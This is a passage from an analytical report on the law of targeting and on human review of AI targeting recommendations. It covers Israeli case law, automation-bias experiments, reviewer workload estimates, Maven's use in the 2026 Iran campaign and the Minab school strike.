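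The argument concerns autonomous weapons, but it also applies to a human officer who must order a strike whenever a score and a casualty estimate meet fixed conditions, though not to one who may refuse. On this view, an arrangement can be unlawful even with a person at every step, and a standing authorisation can be lawful if it leaves enough room for judgement.

One objection to Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument is that armies have always given orders in advance, and Article 57 contains no separate duty to exercise discretion. Administrative law also allows officials to follow a general policy if they remain willing to make exceptions. Lieblich and Benvenisti can reply that words such as "excessive" are open-ended because the drafters could not foresee every case, and that a fixed formula removes the flexibility they were meant to provide.

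The treaty's text favours the permissive reading on who must decide, since it specifies neither a rank nor a procedure. That reading is much weaker if it implies that a commander can complete the legal assessment in advance. He can approve strikes ahead of time, but he cannot verify people whom nobody has found yet or weigh the harm to neighbours whose presence nobody has checked. Wolf reaches a compatible conclusion about decision-support systems, arguing that human oversight remains essential but that an army must also take precautions before any name reaches an operator, for instance when it chooses the signs the software will use to identify people.

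### The Israeli court's ruling of 2006

In December 2006, Israel's highest court ruled on a challenge to the government's policy of killing suspected terrorists in the West Bank and Gaza. *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (HCJ 769/02) held that customary law neither always prohibits such killings nor always permits them. The military must examine each case beforehand, and an independent investigation must examine it afterwards.

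The government had argued that terrorists were "unlawful combatants" whom it could attack at any time. The court rejected this argument and held that suspects remain civilians and lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Israel high court rules on targeted killings of terrorist suspects*.

Israel's Supreme Court set four conditions for targeted killings, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Supreme Court Approves Restricted Targeted Killings*. The army must have thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. It may not kill the person if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After the attack, there must be an independent investigation, and the state might have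 to compensate innocent victims.

The judges interpreted direct participation broadly, to include people who plan attacks or send others to carry them out. A committed member of a terrorist organisation who carries out one attack after another does not regain protection during the short rests between them. This is close to the ICRC's later concept of a continuous combat function. Someone who took part once and then withdrew does regain protection. For the many people between these extremes, the court saw no alternative to examining each case.

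The court did not say which officer must conduct that examination, so an army could comply under a standing authorisation, provided it did not treat membership of an organisation, or a score that predicts membership, as enough. It is debatable whether all four conditions apply to the war in Gaza since 2023. The court was considering individually planned killings, often in places where Israeli forces might have made an arrest, whereas the army now regards members of organised armed groups as targets because they belong to them. But the condition of verified information about each person overlaps with the customary duty to verify, which applies however one classifies the target.

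### One strike under both readings

Suppose the phone repairer is at home with his mother at nine in the evening. His score of 83 and the estimate of one civilian death meet the conditions of the standing authorisation. A drone can watch the house until morning, and an analyst could look through his call records in ten minutes. The duty officer orders the strike without asking her to check them.

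The strike is unlawful on both readings. Nothing was urgent, so the ten-minute check was feasible, and even the permissive reading requires feasible checks. No one weighed the mother's life against the advantage of killing this particular man either; the officer established only that the estimate was within the limit.

Now suppose the analyst does check. She finds a recording in which the man orders a rocket crew to fire on a town at dawn, and a second source confirms it. The commander and his lawyers had considered this kind of case when they drafted the authorisation, and reasonably concluded that one civilian death would not be excessive to prevent such an attack. Forces cannot reach the house to arrest him, and no other method would spare his mother. The duty officer confirms that the facts match the authorisation and orders the strike. The authorisation does not allow her to refuse when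 the facts match.

This strike is lawful on the permissive reading because people checked the current facts and the result is reasonable. It would still be wrong under Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument, because the only officer who knew this man's situation could not have decided otherwise.

Suppose finally that, minutes before the strike, the man phones his brother to say he has called off the launch and will give himself up in the morning. The authorisation has no condition covering this. Killing him would now achieve very little, so his mother's death would probably be excessive and the officer must stop the attack. If she has no power to do so, the strike is unlawful even on the permissive reading. The two readings therefore give different results only on nights when nothing unexpected happens, and a lawyer reviewing the authorisation beforehand cannot know which nights those will be.

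## What a human reviewer adds to a machine's recommendation

Under case-by-case approval, an officer looks at each name before an attack. This protects civilians only if the officer notices when the software is wrong. Reviewers accept some wrong recommendations because of automation bias and reject some correct ones because of algorithm aversion, an undue distrust of software.

Civilians can die when operators distrust a correct machine identification, though most of the debate about military software concerns automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recalls that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

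### West Point cadets and the general public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, in nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail of each pictured aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an answer, and participants could keep or change theirs. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

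In the easier rounds, participants could work out the answer by comparing the picture with a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of trials in these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both figures include trials in which the advice was correct and this mistake was therefore impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

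Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

West Point's training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They were much better at the task, answering 77 percent of the practice questions correctly, while the public managed 52 percent, which is close to guessing. People who can see the answer for themselves need advice less, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also knew more about AI, partly because they took the test three years later.

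The study reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate distrust. The advice was right in only about half the trials, so the figures would mean that participants rejected correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, and the number of trials suggests that the rejections include cases where people already had the right answer.

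### Israeli personnel and a copy of a real system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a task closer to the work of approving strikes. The researchers built a close copy of a decision-support system that an army had used for targeting and ran two experiments with it. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

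The finding is about how often people approved strikes, and a lower approval rate does not show that they caught more mistakes. A reviewer who distrusts all software equally will spare some civilians and some fighters without being any better at telling them apart. More information made participants readier to approve strikes, but for the same reason it is hard to know whether they judged better. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A reader who summarised the paper there noted that participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

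### Earlier experiments

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave their aircraft test to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on an algorithm's advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make officers rely on software more before further training makes them rely on it less.

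Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much greater deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They showed 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online a rapid series of images, each marked for about two thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

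When the robot gave a different answer, participants reversed their judgement in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online. Participants who were more confident at the start were more likely to keep their answer. Participants overall were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

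Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had only a faint memory of the evidence and could not look at it again. Under those conditions it was reasonable to give weight to a machine partner that might have been more accurate, and nobody had told them that its answers were random. The experiment is therefore most relevant to reviewers who see a score but not the records behind it.

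Approving a strike also requires a judgement about how much civilian harm is acceptable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48 percent changed their choice, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. An officer's judgement of what is proportionate may therefore depend on the most recent advice, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

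### How far the results apply to war

No lives depended on the decisions in these experiments, and participants with nothing at stake may not bother to check the machine's recommendations. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from paid online workers doing tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found weaker effects or none, which suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem.

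A wrong recommendation can mislead expert reviewers even when they can examine the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers had arranged the initial run of correct suggestions to win the radiologists' trust, and the later error rate was high, so the figures do not carry over directly to hospitals or to strikes.

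Other medical results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, while correct advice led them to fix 29 mistakes. A 2025 study of 223 dermatologists found that they relied little on AI. But in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a later pilot study, participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. These results differ too much for anyone to apply a figure from one experiment to a military headquarters.

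The conditions of targeting could make reviewers more or less careful than these participants. Knowing that a mistake will kill a family may make an officer look harder, as the Israeli results suggest. But participants in the aircraft and symbol tests gave their own answer before they heard the adviser's. An officer working through a target list sees the software's answer first, so he has no earlier judgement to defend.

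In the aircraft test, the automated advice was also wrong about half the time. If only one name in ten on a list is wrong, a reviewer may stop looking for mistakes after a long run of correct names. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the software may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

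None of these experiments tested what happens when a superior tells reviewers not to check. The Israeli officers who described 20-second reviews said they had instructions to confirm only that the target was a man. If so, the reviews were brief because of an order, and training officers to resist automation bias would not have changed that.

### What review does to a list of 1,000 names

In this invented example, software lists 1,000 people, 900 of them fighters. An attentive reviewer removes half of the non-fighters and wrongly removes 5 percent of the fighters. A reviewer who approves almost everything removes 5 percent of the non-fighters and 0.5 percent of the fighters. The last column shows a reviewer who distrusts the software but cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, and so rejects one name in five at random. Some figures include half a person because they are averages.

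| | No review | Attentive review | Near-automatic approval | Random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left on the list | 100 | 50 | 95 | 80 |
| Fighters left on the list | 900 | 855 | 895.5 | 720 |
| Names left | 1,000 | 905 | 990.5 | 800 |
| Share of the list that is correct | 90% | 94.5% | 90.4% | 90% |

Attentive review removes 50 wrongly listed people from the list, along with 45 fighters. A commander may object to losing the fighters, but staff can collect more evidence on them and resubmit their names. Near-automatic approval removes only five of the 100 people listed by mistake, so the list barely changes even though the army formally requires case-by-case approval. Attentive review still leaves the other 50 wrongly listed people exposed to attack.

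Refusing names at random reduces the number of people attacked but leaves the list just as inaccurate, so a high refusal rate does not prove that reviewers are doing their job well. A low rate, however, can prove that they are missing most of the errors. The near-automatic reviewer refuses about 10 names in 1,000, and since 100 are wrong, he cannot have caught more than a tenth of the errors. An investigator can work this out from just the refusal rate and a reasonable estimate of the list's accuracy.

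An army could test its reviewers by adding files with known answers to their queue without telling them which ones. It would then know how many errors they catch and how many correct names they reject.

### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

Reviewers have to see the evidence itself. People defer to software more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In the earlier hypothetical case of the phone repairer, the reviewer would have to open the call records and see whom he called and when. An on-screen summary such as "frequent contact with known members" repeats the software's reasoning and leaves out his hundreds of calls to everyone else.

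The same review warns that explanations of that kind do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on the design of decision aids, written and visual explanations did little to help people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but questions from the AI helped significantly. Displaying the question "What else could explain these calls?" may therefore help more than listing the reasons for the score.

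A reviewer with full access to one file still cannot tell from it what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one, from a process that has narrowed the choice before the commander is aware of it. For instance, an officer who reviews only flagged names will not learn that the software failed to flag a much more important fighter next door.

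Too little time makes reviewers more lenient and less reliable. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI output, cites evidence that when promotions give patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made the errors from automation bias larger, but did not make the bias more frequent.

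The effort needed to reject a recommendation matters, as well as the time allowed to review it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work. A form that lets an officer approve a strike with one click but requires a written page to refuse it encourages approval.

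A reviewer also needs a source of information that the software did not use. The records behind a score may expose a bad inference, but will otherwise lead the reviewer to the same mistakes as the software. In the symbol experiments, participants became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random. Two officers who read the same record could reassure each other in the same way. A neighbour's account of the man's shop, or a day of watching who comes in, could contradict the score. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, which would also help keep the reviewer's judgement independent.

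Reviewers must actually be free to refuse a strike. A reviewer whose commander expects a certain number of targets a day will find reasons to approve them. War on the Rocks argues that this is an institutional problem, because doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or as a source of delay. Software designers cannot fix that, but a legislator could ask whether any officer has refused an unusually large number of strikes, and what happened to that officer's career.

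Finally, reviewers need to learn when they were wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that an institution sees only the errors that someone detects. In the invented example, the attentive reviewer reports 50 errors and the near-automatic one reports five, so a superior who looks only at reported errors may conclude that the near-automatic reviewer had the better list. Assessments after a strike do not correct this if they record the damage but not whether the dead man was a fighter. A separate team could re-examine a random sample of both approved and refused names and tell reviewers the results. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that some officers would then adjust how far they trust the software.

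### Watching a system with the power to stop it

Some arrangements give people a weaker role, in which the system proceeds by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. Military writers call this "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the system cannot act until a person approves.

Requiring an officer's approval differs from giving her a veto in what happens when she does nothing. Suppose a system identifies 40 targets in an hour and she can examine ten of them properly. If each attack needs her approval, the other 30 wait. If the system attacks unless she stops it, those 30 attacks go ahead unexamined. If she catches half of the errors among the ten she examines, she will then stop only about one mistaken attack in eight.

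People who watch a system can also miss problems it has not flagged, which is a different form of automation bias from following wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have found this in aviation and in monitoring tasks. The West Point experiment could not test for it, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Its fairly encouraging results are therefore weak evidence about officers who supervise a weapon.

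During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a complicated series of human and machine failures, in which the army's established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings made it easier for an automated aid's error to end in an attack.

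Both batteries had human crews, so having someone present was not enough. A general instruction to distrust the machine would not have been a good remedy either, because aboard the Vincennes the machine's output was correct and the crew overruled it. A supervisor needs some way to tell whether the machine is right, such as a second sensor or radio contact with whoever controls the airspace, and enough time to use it.

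### The case for a rule made in calm

Supporters of standing authorisations can challenge this comparison's assumption that human review is worth improving by arguing that the person on duty is often the weakest part of the process. A commander with time to draft a rule can test it on hundreds of old cases, whereas an exhausted officer approving strikes at four in the morning may decide the fortieth case differently from the first.

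The evidence gives this reply some support. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) studied people searching for undersea threats with automatic cues. The cues did not improve detection when the searchers were alert, and tired searchers became more confident in their false alarms. In the imaginary war, 28 of the 62 cadets changed their minds about civilian deaths twice in one session. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that people who must keep pace with a machine will fail and, at worst, hide their failures.

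A good rule could easily produce a more accurate list than near-automatic approval. Suppose the commander forbids attacks on anyone identified solely by evidence from a single phone, and this removes 40 of the 100 errors in the invented list along with 90 of the 900 fighters. The remaining list is 93.1 percent correct, compared with 90.4 percent after near-automatic approval and 94.5 percent after attentive review. The rule works equally well at any hour, but it spares twice as many fighters as the attentive reviewer does.

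The commander can also apply the rule first and then have the attentive reviewer examine the resulting list. If the reviewer catches errors at the same rate as before, the list becomes 96.2 percent correct. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the rule has already removed some of the obvious mistakes. But the rule also shortens the list, which gives the reviewer more time for each name.

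The reply is strongest where a commander can foresee the mistakes. Evidence from a single phone is a known weakness, and a written rule guards against it better than asking every officer to remember it. Lawyers can also read and correct a written rule, whereas a tired officer may leave no record of his reasons. But a bad rule causes the same mistake in every case until someone changes it, and no drafter can list every innocent reason for calling a fighter. If the evidence against the phone repairer came from two phones, his own and the one in his shop, the rule would not protect him. His safety would still depend on a reviewer who opened the call records and was free to refuse the strike.

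## How much time approval takes, and when speed matters

A standing authorisation by itself shortens only one of the stages that lead to a strike, the wait for permission. This matters because the usual argument against case-by-case approval is that armies do not have time for a reviewer to open the call records.

### Where the hours go

The table gives invented timings for a strike on the phone repairer.

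| Stage | Analysts find him, senior officer approves | Software finds him, senior officer approves | Software finds him, standing authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding him and assembling a file | 48 hours | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Checking his call records | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Getting permission | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 minute |
| Getting a drone into position | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
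| Total | 50 hours 50 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes | 56 minutes |

Software saves nearly two days here, and the standing authorisation saves about two hours more. Most of those two hours pass while staff try to reach the senior officer, who may be asleep or in a meeting. An army could avoid much of that wait, and still have a person decide on each target, by keeping more officers on duty who have the authority to approve strikes.

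A commander can also shorten the checking by declaring that a score of 80 is enough evidence. This saves ten minutes at most and removes the step most likely to clear the man. It may save no time, because an analyst can read the call records while the drone is in the air. If the check was feasible, skipping it would also breach the duty to verify.

Real approval times vary enormously. The American president took 58 days on average to approve a target in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, but a major at a headquarters might answer in minutes. Other stages can take longer than the check or the major's decision. The American military plans its daily air sorties over a 72-hour cycle, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from a Georgetown University research centre (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). If a strike has to wait for that plan, a ten-minute check takes up about 0.2 percent of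 the time available.

### What Maven made faster

The best-known figures on the Maven Smart System come from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps's first experiment with the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every American combatant command had licences by early 2026.

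The comparison measures labour, but not how long each target took from discovery to attack or how many targets were correct. The two dates are also 19 years apart, so other improvements in equipment may account for part of the saving.

The smaller staff has less time to review each target. Suppose a headquarters has to handle 1,000 targets in a day and everyone works eight hours. With 2,000 people, it can spend 16 hours of work on each target. With 20 people, it can spend less than ten minutes on everything from finding the target to choosing a weapon. Software may do most of that work well, but if a headquarters cuts its staff as fast as software reduces their workload, it has nobody free to question the results.

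American forces reached roughly that pace in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. American forces reportedly hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days.

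A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but the time officers had for each can't be calculated from that rate. Many people can work at once, and Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reviewed targets before the war. A suggested target is also not yet an approved strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions, and that AI could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds. Both statements can be true, and the time a person spent on each decision can't be worked out from either.

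Speeding up one stage moves the delay to another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of artillery units, which will run out of ammunition quickly if targeting becomes faster and resupply does not. Human review could likewise become the next bottleneck, which would put commanders under pressure to shorten it.

### Reading 37,000 files

The Israeli officers who described Lavender said there was no time to investigate every junior militant. Their figures allow a rough check of that claim. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. The table divides this work among reviewers working eight hours a day.

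| | 20 seconds each | Ten minutes each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reviewing time | 206 hours | 6,167 hours | 37,000 hours |
| With 20 reviewers | 1.3 days | 39 days | 231 days |
| With 100 reviewers | About 2 hours | 8 days | 46 days |

A hundred reviewers could therefore have spent ten minutes on every name in little more than a week. It is uncertain whether the army could have found that many. Analysts who can read the raw intelligence are scarce in Israel and elsewhere. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts.

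But the army did not need to review the whole list before it attacked anyone. By its own count, it was striking more than 400 targets a day. Many of these were presumably buildings, but even if all 400 had been people on Lavender's list, spending ten minutes on each would have taken 67 hours a day, or the work of nine people. Spending an hour on each would have taken 50 people. Reviewers can read tomorrow's files while aircraft attack today's targets, so case-by-case approval mainly requires more staff and adds little delay to any one strike.

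Someone reviewing the file can notice in ten minutes that a man's calls fall during shop hours, but watching his shop for a day takes a drone or an informant that the army may need elsewhere. The calculation therefore counters the claim that there was no time to look at the evidence already on file, but not the claim that the army lacked the capacity to collect more.

### Targets that cannot wait

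Some targets disappear before a strike can be approved. A lorry with a rocket launcher can fire and drive away before a distant officer answers the telephone. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, more civilians may die from a slow approval than from a hasty one.

When an attack is already under way, there may be no time for a separate decision on each target. An officer who had to approve each interception often could not decide before the missile landed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have had automatic modes since the 1980s.

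The enemy's speed also matters. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and armies hope AI will speed up their cycle. If one side's artillery can fire on a newly located gun in two minutes and the other side needs ten, the slower side will lose guns and crews before it can use them. An army cannot fix this by itself, because the enemy does not have to adopt the same approval rules.

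Speed can also protect bystanders. A drone operator who sees a man alone in a yard may have only a few minutes before the man's children come out. If approval takes an hour, it may no longer reflect who is in the yard.

These arguments are convincing for missiles in flight and for crews who are about to fire, because the target's behaviour is much of the evidence against it and there is less to look up. They are only partly convincing for a senior commander who shows himself for half an hour. Staff can establish who he is and weigh his importance weeks earlier, so on the day they only have to check whether this is the same man and who is with him.

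The arguments for fast approval are weak when the target is a junior fighter whom the army can follow home. A man who sleeps at the same address most nights will usually be there tomorrow, so the officer reviewing his file has time. If an army argues that it has to kill thousands of such men before the group can reorganise, it needs to get through more files each week, which it can do by assigning more reviewers.

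Fixed buildings are the least urgent targets, except at the start of a war, when surprise is greatest and aircraft, weapons or people may leave a base once the first bombs fall. But a country that chooses when to attack can check its target list beforehand.

### What armies do with the time they save

Software that assembles target files faster gives a commander a choice between more scrutiny and more targets. In a hypothetical headquarters, 20 people each work on one file at a time, spending three and a half hours assembling it and half an hour checking it, so together they complete 40 files in an eight-hour day. If software cuts assembly to ten minutes, they can complete 240 files a day with the same half-hour check, or stay at 40 and check each one for three hours and 50 minutes.

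The software does not determine which of these options a commander chooses, but one whose government is asking for more targets, as Israel's was in October 2023, will probably choose the 240. Early evidence from the American campaign also suggests that review did not grow with the number of targets. The Wall Street Journal, cited by The Decoder, warned that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, before the war, Defense Secretary Hegseth had sharply scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

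The other problem is outdated information. Supporters of fast approval are right that information about a target becomes less reliable with every hour of delay, but the same is true of the information behind a stored approval. Israeli forces, for example, reportedly bombed houses that the target had already left. Errors can be much larger when the information is years old, and cutting approval from two hours to one minute does not update it. American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.

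### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the attack from videos and interviews, reported at least one.

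The target was a building rather than a person on a list, and there is no report that forces struck it under a standing authorisation. Senior commanders approved the strikes using a description of the site that had been wrong for about ten years.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The school also had its own website and was active on social media.

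The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed the school as part of the base in its target database. The Decoder reports that this database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years late. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the target database, and the note never reached commanders.

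Staff looked at the building several times without correcting its database entry. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) says that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had been standing for at least three years, and staff could have caught the mistake by comparing even these old images with the database.

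Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published its own account. If the sources are right, this was close to the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode the system's warning.

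American procedure allows for optional vetting by intelligence agencies, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

Lack of time is a weak defence here, because commanders could have postponed strikes on sites whose entries carried warnings. Analysts reportedly could not update every entry before the attack began, which is believable for a country the size of Iran. Checking a current satellite image and searching the web might take ten minutes per site, so 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. Some sites would need much longer, but a school with a website probably would not. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded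 two weeks after the strike that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Software could do part of this check. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would flag anything odd for a person to review. That would help only if the person had time to look and commanders did not bypass these alerts the way they reportedly bypassed existing ones.

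### How many people died

The prosecutor in Minab gave the most detailed count, which Crust News reproduces. The final figure of 156 consists of 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.

Other figures are higher. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults. In March the chair of the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran spoke of more than 168 dead, the vast majority of them girls (UN News, 2026). American reports that month gave at least 165 (Michigan Public) or at least 175 (Turse, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). In July, *Cortez Masto, Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Report on U.S. Bombing* (2026), a press release from Senator Cortez Masto's office, put the toll at about 175, including 120 children.

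YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026) reported that the UN mission's own figure was at least 156 by September. This matches the prosecutor's list, so 156 is probably the best number available. Some reports give 168 as the total and others give it as the number of children, so some of the higher totals may come from confusing the two.

### What is known about AI's role

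Within days of the strike on a school in Iran, critics blamed AI. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people and attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. In October, however, Bloomberg reported that the military's own investigation had blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI.

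These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong entry in the database, and other people may then have trusted a list that software drew from it. A human planner reading the same entry could have made the same mistake, but could not have gone through 1,000 entries in a day. No public evidence shows whether Maven or Claude proposed the school or an analyst had listed it long before. The system's logs should show which happened, whether the approving officer saw the warning, and how long the file was open.

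The UN mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Aiming at the building is consistent with the outdated entry, since commanders who believed the building was part of a naval base would also have aimed at it.

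### The unreleased investigation

The US military opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command. He reportedly submitted a first version in April, and Central Command kept it. An official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

By early July, the military had also not ordered the third stage of its damage assessment, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence that normally follows a noteworthy strike. Staff had completed the first two stages within a week of the strike, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. One American official said the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but another source said both could have gone ahead together. Sources also said that only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had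 learned from interviews, although it might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

On 13 July, about two dozen Democratic senators sent the Pentagon a letter giving it a week to hand over the full report and a public version (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The Pentagon had released neither by mid-October. Bloomberg then reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months.

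## Conditions on a standing authorisation and what official rules require

In the Iran campaign, commanders reportedly approved strikes despite warnings from targeting software that some of the intelligence was out of date. A standing authorisation depends on safeguards like these warnings because the commander who grants it will not review each case. In most real arrangements, a commander gives permission in advance but attaches conditions that send some cases back for a decision.

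### Eight conditions and how they fail

| Condition | Failure it guards against | Sign that it is not working |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The permission outlasts the facts behind it | Commanders renew it in the same words, without new evidence |
| Area | Officers strike places whose residents nobody considered | Staff redraw the boundary to take in targets they have already found |
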